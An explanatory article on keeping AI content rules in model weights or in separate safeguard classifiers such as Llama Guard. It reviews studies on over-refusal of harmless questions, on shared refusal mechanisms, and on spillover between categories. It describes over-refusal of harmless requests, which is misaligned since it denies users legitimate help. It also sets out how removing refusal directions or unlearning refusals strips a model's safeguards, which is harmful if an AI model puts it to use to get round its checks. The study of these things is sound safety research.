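# Separate safety classifiers as a way to change content rules by category without retraining the model

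## Where a category rule can be kept: in the model or in a separate classifier

Companies that offer large language models to the public limit what the models will help with, usually by subject, such as weapons, computer intrusion, self-harm, hate speech or biology. A category rule defines what the system allows and blocks for one such subject. A developer can put the rule into effect in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior and that only training changes, or in a separate classifier. A model trained partly on examples of refusing will turn a request down in its own words, which is called an in-model refusal. A safeguard classifier is a separate system that works alongside the main model, the one that answers the user, and labels a request, an answer or both as allowed or not under a policy. Many services use both methods.

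Where a rule is kept matters most when the rule has to change. Suppose a developer's system refuses too many biology questions from students and patients. The developer wants it to answer more of them without changing how it handles other topics, such as weapons, hacking and self-harm.

### Changing the biology rule

Suppose first that the rule is in the weights. No passage in the weights states it, so the developer has nothing to edit and must work through examples. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes the usual method: developers change the share of refusals in the fine-tuning data, the examples for a late stage of training, and then train again. For biology that means collecting harmless questions that the model now refuses, writing good answers to them, mixing these with the rest of the safety data and running the training. (*Refusal Tokens* proposes a way round the repetition. The model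 learns to begin its reply with a marker for refusing or for answering, and the operator later adjusts how probable the refusal marker must be before the model refuses. The dial exists only if the developer trained it in beforehand.)

Larger policy changes follow the same route, and putting a new rule in the weights in effect means making a new model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares training a model to refuse with a newer kind of safety training that focuses on whether the output is safe. The researchers trained two variants of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture and pretraining data, and changed only the safety training.

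The developer then has to recheck every category, because training on one also changes the model's behavior in others. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to give one answer to one prompt makes the same answer more likely for related prompts, roughly in proportion to a similarity measure between them. In the paper's experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety fine-tuning, though ideally only toxic prompts should have drawn more refusals. This is evidence about tightening a rule, but the same mechanism ought to apply to loosening one, so that training the model to answer biology questions also makes it more willing to answer related questions about chemistry or poisons. A developer who finds such a shift has to add corrective examples and train again.

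If the rule is in a classifier, the developer can change the biology policy by retraining the classifier on new labelled examples, without changing the main model's weights. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used it to make new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The system sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them outright, and in Anthropic's tests it sent about 85% fewer biology requests there after the change.

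This is almost exactly the opening task, and it still took several weeks. The developer retrained a component other than the main model. The announcement gives no refusal figures for other categories, so it alone cannot show that refusal rates there stayed the same.

### The path of a request

A student asks why some vaccine makers have to grow the live virus they want to protect people from. In a system with checks at both ends, an input classifier first scores the question and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If the question passes, the main model either answers or refuses, and an output classifier then checks the answer. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes such classifiers as filters wrapped around the model and notes that a service may screen inputs, outputs or both. *Qwen3Guard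 Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of safeguard classifiers, including a streaming version that can intervene while the main model is still generating its answer, without retraining the main model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model takes in, including memory, files and web search results. An innocent question can therefore trigger the biology classifier because of the paper attached to it.

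If a classifier flags a request before any output, the system can refuse it. Anthropic's programming interface returns this refusal as a normal response, not an error, with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually the name of the category, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the classifier flags something after output has begun, the user gets a cut-off answer, which the same document advises developers to treat as incomplete and discard. The system can also hand the flagged request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The choice of model can depend on the category. For Fable 5, Anthropic currently names Claude Opus 5 for biology and Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The second model has its own safeguards and may block the request again.

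A system can also log the flag and let the answer through, leaving any action to a later review. That review requires keeping the traffic, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 and models of equal or greater capability.

### Measuring whether categories move together

"Change nothing else" is a claim that a developer can test. Coupling means that a change made to the rule for one category alters behavior in another. To measure it, fix a set of prompts in category B, record the share the system refuses, change the rule for category A, and run the same prompts again:

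coupling of B to A = refusal rate in B after the change − refusal rate in B before it

If the results for B change no more than they would between repeated runs, the two rules are decoupled. B needs two prompt sets, one that the system should refuse and one of harmless questions, because a change can affect the results on one set but not the other. The developer also has to confirm that the results for A changed, since otherwise the test can't show whether the rules are decoupled.

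Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, ran essentially this test on weights. For one category at a time, they located the parts of a model that contribute most to refusing, which make up less than 5% of its parameters. They trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, and allowed only those parts to change. They then added the difference between the copies to the original model and tested the edited models on SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark of 440 prompts in 44 categories. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, after an edit aimed only at the crime category.

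| Category of test prompt | Refused before the edit | Refused after the edit for crime |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.3% | 98.3% |
| Hate | 76.2% | 95.0% |
| Legal advice | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Sexual content | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Health | 50.0% | 90.0% |

Refusals rose more in every neighboring category than in the target, partly because crime had little room left to rise. The spread was less even in a smaller model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, where an edit for crime raised refusals of legal prompts from 30% to 95% and an edit for hate raised them only to 55%. Each of these numbers comes from a single training run, some of the subsets are very small, and a targeted edit that strengthens refusal differs from ordinary retraining that weakens it. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the crime edit raised Llama's refusals only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so most of the increase was on requests that many developers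 would want refused anyway, even though the edit didn't target them. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the spread to mechanisms that the categories share, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the internal directions behind refusal follow the reason for refusing more than the topic.

Retraining a separate classifier for biology cannot affect other categories through the main model's weights, because those weights do not change. It can still affect them in two narrower ways. Some prompts belong to two categories at once, such as a question about growing a pathogen as a weapon. A single classifier may also serve many categories, and retraining it for biology could then shift its labels for self-harm, just as retraining the main model could. Research on image classifiers gives some reason to take this second possibility seriously. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive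 Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers trained under one safety policy fitted it so closely that their performance collapsed under policies they had not seen.

The measurement has to count refusals from every part of the system. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) show how to do this for biology. Their benchmark has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones, many of them deliberately close to the boundary. They ran each prompt ten times and recorded a refusal whenever the provider's interface reported a refusal or a content filter. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for.

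They also repeated the test on four models within weeks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky prompts to 73.5%, while its answer rate on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Its interface-level refusals rose from none to almost 100%. Google appears to have tightened a rule outside the weights with little effect on legitimate biology, though the interface signal does not show what Google changed, and the benchmark covers no other category. Over the same interval, GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer of the risky prompts and Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer. A tester who compares results from different dates could easily mistake such drift for coupling.

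### How refusals add up

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists classifier refusals and refusals written by the model as separate types, with different formats. The difference is small for the user, since either the classifier or the model can stop an answer on its own.

Suppose that the main model refuses 6% of harmless biology questions and the classifier blocks 10%. These are invented figures, but they are not extreme: most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. Of 100 harmless questions the classifier stops 10. The other 90 reach the main model, which refuses 6% of them, or 5.4. If the two parts err independently, the loss is

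1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.154, or 15.4%.

Switching the classifier off brings this down to 6% and no further.

The two parts' errors are probably not independent, because the same questions, full of words like "toxin" and "virulence", are likely to trip both. The total share of questions stopped is only 10% if the classifier blocks every question that the model refuses, and 16% if the two never overlap. The overlap also affects how much the developer with the biology task gains from removing the classifier. With independent errors, removing it allows answers to 9.4 more questions in every hundred. With complete overlap, it allows answers to only 4 more, because the model still refuses the other 6. Where a fallback is available, some of the questions that the classifier stops still get answers, but from a weaker model.

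A classifier can therefore add restrictions to those in the weights but cannot remove any. A developer who wants to loosen the biology rule later has to train the main model to answer biology questions freely and leave the blocking to the classifier. The same constraint applies to OpenAI's models for cybersecurity work. The main model then lacks that rule when it is run without the classifier.

### Four questions for any arrangement

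Real systems mix these elements in different proportions, and four questions bring out how far each one would help with the biology task.

A developer can put a category rule in the main model's weights, in the classifier's weights, in a threshold, or in a policy text that the classifier receives with each request. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the rule in a library of decided cases. The system finds stored cases similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote of their labels.

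*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) observes that fine-tuned classifiers need new data and retraining whenever the policy changes. Other classifiers need less retraining. In the comparison by Piao and colleagues, users of Meta's Llama Guard can exempt a whole category but must retrain for structural changes, while Google's ShieldGemma allows changes to its prompt and threshold. With *Case as Judge*, the developer edits the library without retraining anything.

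Whether the developer can loosen the rule as well as tighten it depends on how much the main model refuses on its own. A test with the classifier on can measure this only if it records whether the model or the classifier refused.

The most obvious drawback for users is false positives, harmless requests that a classifier flags. Checks also take time. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that heavy layering can add delay. When a Claude model declines a streamed request before producing output, the wait for the fallback model's first words includes the failed attempt. Users may also be charged for a refusal. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a biology refusal that arrives before any output but not for a cybersecurity one, and its stated reason is that it measures few false positives in biology.

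## Experiments on whether refusals in different categories share one mechanism

A developer who retrains a model to answer more biology questions could weaken its refusals about hacking or self-harm if the same mechanism produces all of them. Researchers have looked for a shared mechanism in two ways. Steering experiments leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to see what makes it refuse. Retraining experiments change the weights so that the model refuses more or less in one category, then measure refusals in the others. Only retraining resembles what the developer would do. Steering can reveal that refusals in several categories share part of their mechanism, but not whether training on one category would change that part.

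### How a refusal direction is computed

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each layer of the model updates this list, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Directions in this space often correspond to properties of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

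To find a direction for refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at the same layer and the same position near the end of each prompt, average each set, and subtract:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as length and phrasing, and keeps what separates the two sets.

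The claim that refusal depends on one such direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each layer at several token positions. They then used 32 more prompts of each type to pick the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing little else. They did this for 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

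Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along the direction, the models refused less often and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, which also came from a test set of 100. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because an answer without such a phrase is not necessarily harmful, they also used a safeguard classifier, Llama Guard 2, to rate the answers to the harmful instructions.

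This is strong evidence for a common control over refusals of harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about individual categories, because Arditi and colleagues pooled all the harmful prompts both to compute the direction and to measure its effect. Averaging across subjects preserves what they have in common and would mostly remove anything specific to biology or hacking.

### Eleven categories and eleven directions

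*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeats the calculation one category at a time, on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six of its 11 categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that a model cannot sensibly fulfil, because they need abilities it lacks, treat it as a person, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. The last category contains harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each category, the researchers compared 32 prompts that call for a refusal with 32 harmless ones.

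The refusal directions differed between categories. In Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety and content-policy directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for requests the model cannot fulfil.

The researchers then added each direction in turn while the model answered 200 prompts, half of them harmful. They had chosen the prompts so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. With 10 of the directions, Llama and Qwen also refused most prompts in both groups. The eleventh, the direction for incomplete requests, raised Llama's refusals only to 65% of harmful and 70% of harmless prompts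 and had practically no effect in Qwen.

The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those from the safety datasets produced warnings about harm and illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals based on missing knowledge and those based on safety. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, most in Llama models and least in Gemma models, and the model's stated reason tended to match the direction.

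Adding a direction strongly enough to make a model refuse almost everything could easily hide differences between categories. At lower strengths, the directions gave broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts, though those for non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually. These tests show only that adding a direction is enough to cause refusal, not that the model normally uses that direction.

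Removing directions is a better test of whether the categories share one mechanism, but the results are more mixed. When the researchers removed a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, Qwen stopped refusing 87% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, Llama 70% and Gemma 81%. Removing a direction computed from one category usually had much less effect. In Gemma, no such direction reversed more than about 14% of refusals. In Qwen, the share ranged from under 1% to 73.5%, with the highest figure for the direction computed from wrongly refused harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that the categories share a substantial component that no single category captures well.

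A discrepancy in the paper makes it harder to judge how separate the safety categories are. According to the text, removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. But in the results for the combined set of prompts, removing the direction for core safety prompts reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Refusals from other categories in the combined set would lower these percentages, but probably not to 2%.

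### Shared and category-specific features

A direction computed as an average may blend several things that the model represents separately. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. They can then suppress chosen features and see how the model's answers change. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds a small core of features that recur across its 11 categories, and many that are specific to one or a few.

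Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether refusal depends more on features shared across categories of harmful request or on category-specific features. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and seven categories, each of which the models refused more than 80% of the time. For each category, they listed the features that most influenced refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven lists. The researchers suppressed either the shared features or the category-specific ones, held the other group fixed, and used a classifier to judge whether the model now gave a harmful answer.

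Suppressing the shared features led to more harmful answers in every category than suppressing features from a different category, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also led to more harmful answers than suppressing the category's own specific features. In Llama, suppressing only those specific features did little to reduce refusals.

Yeo and colleagues suggest that the specific features respond to a harmful subject, such as violence or drugs, and activate the shared ones, which then produce the refusal. A further test supports this order. When they suppressed features that represent harm, the probability that the model began its response with "I", the usual first word of its refusals, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by only 0.06 and 0.04.

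If that account is right, the model recognizes each category separately but refuses through a shared step. Training it to answer harmless biology questions might teach it to tell harmless biology from dangerous biology, which should not affect hacking refusals. Or the training might weaken the shared step, which would weaken hacking refusals too. If the training set contains only biology questions that the model should answer, both outcomes fit it equally well.

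*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that different kinds of refusal use separate parts of a model. The study compared two types of prompt that Gemma-2-9B always refused or deflected: requests for harmful instructions, and questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions say. For each type, the researchers found the 250 features in a middle layer that were most active relative to their activity on ordinary factual questions, switched them off, and counted refusals again.

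| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Those for questions about the model | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| Random features | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each intervention mainly affected its own category, and the random control had no effect. But the tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and the fall to 35% overstates the change. These refusal rates come from counting typical refusal phrases, and much of the drop was a change of wording. When a language model judged the same answers, formal refusals of questions about the model fell from 65% to 40%, while vaguer deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of the answers after the intervention did neither.

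The separation also broke down in a late layer, where switching off the features for harmful requests raised Gemma's compliance on questions about itself by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, nearly as much as the 0.75 points on harmful requests. These two categories differ far more than biology and hacking do. A model declines to reveal its instructions for a different reason than it declines to explain a nerve agent, whereas dangerous biology and hacking requests both count as harmful. The experiment doesn't show whether refusals about biology and hacking would separate as well.

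*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* identifies several refusal directions that function independently of one another, which is further evidence against a single mechanism. However, each direction could still control refusals in every category, so the finding does not show that different categories use different mechanisms.

The mechanism also seems to differ between model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the information that refusals depend on in four open models. In OLMo-3-7B, refusal depended mostly on a narrow signal of harm, while in Llama-3.1-8B it depended on a broader range of moral content. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo ended its refusals and left its accuracy at moral judgments within two percentage points. In Llama, the same kind of removal lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing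 random directions left it at about 75%. The study does not compare subjects such as biology and hacking, but it suggests that findings about whether categories share a mechanism may not carry over from one model family to another.

### What retraining one category does to the others

Retraining experiments are more relevant to the developer. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse less in one category and measured refusals in six others. Their method, refusal unlearning, collects a model's own refusals on prompts from the chosen category and trains the model to make those refusals less likely. They did this once for cybersecurity and once for a category they call safety, made up of 637 prompts from general safety benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of each test set that two open models refused before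 and after the training.

| Category tested | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral, after cyber training | Mistral, after safety training | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen, after cyber training | Qwen, after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
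| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

After the safety training, cybersecurity refusals fell by 57 points in Mistral and 80 in Qwen, about as much as refusals in the targeted category. Cybersecurity training had a narrower effect, lowering safety refusals by 30 points in Mistral but only 7 in Qwen, and changing refusals about bias by less than 6 points in both models. How much training on one category changes refusals in another therefore depends on the two categories, which of them is trained, and the model.

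The difference may be partly due to how broad the categories are. "Safety" covers many kinds of harm, so training on it may be close to training the model to refuse less in general. Cybersecurity and biology are both narrower, so the cybersecurity results, which are also milder, are the better guide to the developer's task. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the differences between the two models is due to chance. Several categories also started with such low refusal rates that they had little room to fall.

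The spillover also occurred when Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned the models on compliant answers, which is closer to ordinary retraining than unlearning is. Fine-tuning Mistral to answer safety prompts reduced its cybersecurity refusals to 17% and its bias refusals to 45%. In Qwen, they fell to 5% and 34.5%.

The researchers then tried to limit the damage by mixing in refusals from the other categories and ordinary harmless prompts. With unlearning, this restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals to 69.5%, slightly above the original 67%, but its bias refusals only to 56.5%. With fine-tuning, bias refusals returned to 96%, but cybersecurity refusals rose to 99%. A developer who got this result would have repaired the bias category but made cybersecurity much stricter than before, and would need to adjust the model again. In Qwen, neither method fully restored refusals in either category.

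Activations measured before training gave some indication of where the damage would occur. The researchers computed a vector for each of the two target categories in an early layer of Mistral and compared it with activations on prompts from the other categories. The cybersecurity vector was most similar to activations on safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with those of all the other categories. The spillover after training followed much the same pattern. With only two interventions, this is a loose correlation, but a developer could use such a comparison to decide which categories to check most thoroughly.

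Spillover also occurs when a developer tightens a rule. In the targeted edits by Kasliwal and colleagues, an edit for crime raised refusals on hate and legal advice. *Refusal Tokens* reports spillover from ordinary fine-tuning after up to 2,000 refusals were added to training data that had contained almost none. In the added examples, the model declines questions about events after its training data ends, or questions too vague about time to answer. Refusals in other categories that call for refusal rose from about 40% to about 50%, and refusals of plain trivia questions rose from almost none to about 15%. As few as 200 examples raised both.

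They prevented this rise in refusals in the other categories and on trivia by pairing each question the model should refuse with a similar one it should answer, about an event dated within the training period. The pairs train the model to make the specific distinction instead of refusing more in general. For the biology task, the equivalent would be to train on dangerous biology requests that the model must still refuse, alongside the harmless questions it should now answer. It is uncertain whether this would also protect other categories when a developer loosens a rule, because the repairs that Mushtaq and colleagues report were incomplete.

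### Controlling categories inside the model

If retraining for one category disturbs others, a developer could instead build a separate control for each category into the main model. *Refusal Tokens* tests this by replacing the single marker that opens a refusal with five, one for each reason for refusing. The operator can suppress each marker separately or make it easier to trigger.

Suppressing one marker at a time lowered refusals in its own category and had little effect on most others. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its opinion on a stock. The model could refuse many of these for another reason, and when it lost one marker it used a different one. In another test, making two markers easier to trigger raised refusals in their categories from about 85% to 90% and from about 86% to 94%, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from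 11.6% to 11.9%. In a version of the model with a single marker for all refusals, the same setting roughly doubled refusals of harmless questions, to 22.8%.

All safety refusals share one of the five markers, so this version could not loosen the rules on biology without also loosening those on hacking. To do that, a developer would have to define a marker for each subject. The markers also don't fully control what the model writes. In one test, the single-marker model produced the marker for answering 323 times but then refused in 46 of those cases.

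Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, had the same problem when they tried to reduce unnecessary refusals. In one example, raising the probability of the marker for answering made the model produce the marker and then a refusal. They instead adjusted the activations of a Llama 3 8B model trained with the five markers, after computing a direction for each category. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, estimates whether a prompt is harmful. The system then pushes the activations toward or away from refusal, along the direction of the category to which the model assigns the highest probability.

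On average across the benchmarks, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 17.1% to 3.4%, and refusals of harmful prompts rose from 65.2% to 79.4%. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. These averages do not show whether a push in one category affected refusals in another.

The separate directions seem to come from the marker training. Alagharu and colleagues computed directions the same way for the base model, before that training, and found almost no similarity, with cosines between −0.006 and 0.123. When they applied a single vector combining the five directions to the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, the benefit nearly disappeared, with refusals of harmless prompts falling by 1.45 percentage points and refusals of harmful ones rising by 0.66. A developer can apparently train a model to keep categories more distinct.

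Other methods don't use the markers. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* describes safety steering with a vector for each category and no further training. Conditional activation steering applies a refusal direction only to prompts that meet a chosen condition. Mushtaq and colleagues point out that steering aimed at one category needs a classifier to recognize that category. This classifier can mistake a harmless biology question for a dangerous one, just as a safeguard classifier outside the model can.

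One advantage of in-model control over a separate classifier is that it can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. But each of these methods requires access to the model's internals while it runs. The tests so far also group refusals mostly by the reason for refusing, whereas a developer who wants to change the biology rule needs to control refusals by subject.

### How strong the case for coupling is

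There is good evidence that refusals in different harm categories share part of their mechanism in small open models, and that careless retraining can spread a change from one category to another. The evidence does not show that every such change spreads. When Mushtaq and colleagues retrained two models for cybersecurity, refusals in several other categories stayed almost the same. None of these studies loosened a rule for biology and then measured refusals on hacking and self-harm, so the size of the effect in the developer's own case is unknown.

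Large commercial models may behave differently. The retraining results above come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but did not separate refusals by category. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where richer or more redundant circuitry might keep the directions separate. Developers of commercial models can also train on far more corrective data than a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

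When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning can also affect whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson found that changing the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, made it refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests and comply with 6 of 10 requests it had refused. If a model can reconsider a refusal as it reasons, an experiment that measures only its activations at the end of the prompt may miss much of what determines the answer. Reasoning could make categories easier to separate, because it can refer to a specific rule, or it could create another way for a change in one category to affect others.

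There is a practical case for a separate classifier even if coupling between refusals in different categories is not inevitable, because a developer cannot rule it out in advance.

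## Llama Guard: a classifier with its categories written in the prompt

Meta designed its Llama Guard classifiers so that a developer could change a category rule by editing text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, made by fine-tuning the general-purpose language model Llama 2 7B. Existing moderation services each enforced a fixed policy, and customers could not retrain them. A developer using Llama Guard sends it a list of forbidden categories with every conversation. If the classifier follows the list, the developer can loosen the biology rule by rewriting one entry, without retraining. The developer can also retrain the classifier, because Meta publishes the weights.

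### The prompt and the verdict

A Llama Guard prompt has four parts.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | An instruction to check either the user's messages or the main model's answers |
| Categories | A numbered list of what counts as unsafe, with or without descriptions |
| Conversation | The user's message and, when the task is to check an answer, the answer as well |
| Answer format | An instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to add a line with the codes of the violated categories |

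In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier should label the question "safe" and the answer "unsafe". With the "unsafe" label, it should also give "O3", the code for criminal planning in the prompt's list of categories.

The original policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The weapons category covered biological agents as well as guns, explosives and chemical weapons.

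Llama Guard is a language model, so it computes a probability for each possible first word of its output. The probability of "unsafe" serves as its score, and the developer can choose the threshold. This one score covers the whole list of categories, and the model outputs category codes only after the verdict. To get a score for a single category, the developer must list only that category in the prompt, as Inan and colleagues did when they measured performance on each category.

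### Training the classifier to use the list

The researchers took the opening messages from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had a Llama model write answers to them, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning, 166 under guns and illegal weapons and only 89 under self-harm. The researchers kept a quarter of the pairs for testing. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors, a small job compared with retraining a large commercial model.

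If every training prompt had contained the same six categories, the classifier could have memorized what they cover and ignored the list. To prevent this, the researchers varied the list from example to example. Sometimes they removed categories the example did not violate and kept its label. Other times they removed the categories it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that a given number did not always refer to the same category.

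Suppose a message asks for pipe bomb instructions. The correct output is "unsafe" if the weapons category is in the list and "safe" if it is missing, so the classifier can get both cases right only by using the list. Leaving out a category is close to what happens when a developer deletes a rule, so the training prepared the first Llama Guard for deletions.

It did not prepare the classifier for a change in a category's wording. To train Llama Guard 2, released in 2024, Meta had a larger model, Llama 2 70B, write new policy descriptions for existing examples so that the correct labels were reversed. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that was trained on similar reversals and lets its operator narrow or expand existing rules or add new ones.

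### What happened when the policy changed

Inan and colleagues tested adaptation on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy. That policy includes categories, such as harassment and graphic violence, for which Llama Guard's policy gives no specific guidance. They scored each set-up by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that violate the policy, and recall is the share of violating prompts that the classifier flags. The area summarizes the trade-off between them over all thresholds, with a perfect classifier scoring 1.

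| Set-up | Score on OpenAI's prompts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard without adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| The same, with two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation service | 0.856 |

Replacing the list raised the score by only 0.010. Llama Guard did well even without the right list, presumably because most of what OpenAI's policy forbids also counts as harmful under Meta's. The classifier could have scored well by applying what it learned about harm in training, so a high score here does not show that it followed the new list. Adding examples raised the score more, which suggests that a developer who rewrites a rule should include a few borderline cases in the prompt.

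Llama Guard scored lower on individual categories than overall, partly because it did not distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. A developer cannot change the rule for just one of these if the classifier treats them as the same.

The researchers also tried further training on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and AI systems. Before this training, with only ToxicChat's policy in the prompt, Llama Guard scored 0.626. Training raised the score, and Llama Guard trained on 20% of the data did about as well as plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. When editing the prompt is not enough, a developer still needs new labelled data, but less than for a classifier built from scratch. Inan and colleagues did not report how this training affected the original six categories, and left such "cross-taxonomy behaviors and trade-offs"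 to other researchers.

Meta has since replaced this classifier three times, so its scores are out of date, but Meta's later tests show more clearly how changing the categories can affect performance. Llama Guard 2 expanded the list from 6 to 11 categories. On a test built for the new list, Meta reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall at one threshold, of 0.665 for the first version and 0.915 for Llama Guard 2. Meta attributes the first version's low score to the added categories. The first version flagged only 2.7% of harmless examples, so it failed mainly by missing violations. Its area under the curve was still 0.854, which suggests that a different threshold would have recovered part of the loss. However, Meta does not specify which list it put in the first version's prompt.

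A classifier can also produce false positives in a category it wasn't trained on. Llama Guard 3 added a category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools a model uses to run programs. In *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta reports that Llama Guard 2, which lacked the category, flagged 67% of the harmless examples in its tests, while Llama Guard 3, which was trained on the category, flagged 12.5%.

### Editing the biology rule

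In Llama Guard 4, the current version, biology comes under category S9, "Indiscriminate Weapons". Suppose the classifier flags the student's question about why some vaccine makers grow live virus.

The developer could delete S9, but this would also remove the rules on nerve gas and nuclear warheads. It might not allow all the biology content either, because S1, "Violent Crimes", covers terrorism. The overlap was more awkward in the original Llama Guard, whose criminal planning category covered any crime that fitted no other category. If a developer deleted the weapons category, a request for bomb instructions would fall under criminal planning, but the training procedure would have labelled the same request "safe".

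Rewording S9 is more precise. The developer could add that the category allows explanations of disease and vaccine production but prohibits instructions for making or spreading a pathogen as a weapon. If the edit works, the score for the student's question falls below the threshold and the score for a request to weaponize anthrax stays above it. Scores for nerve gas, hate and self-harm should not change.

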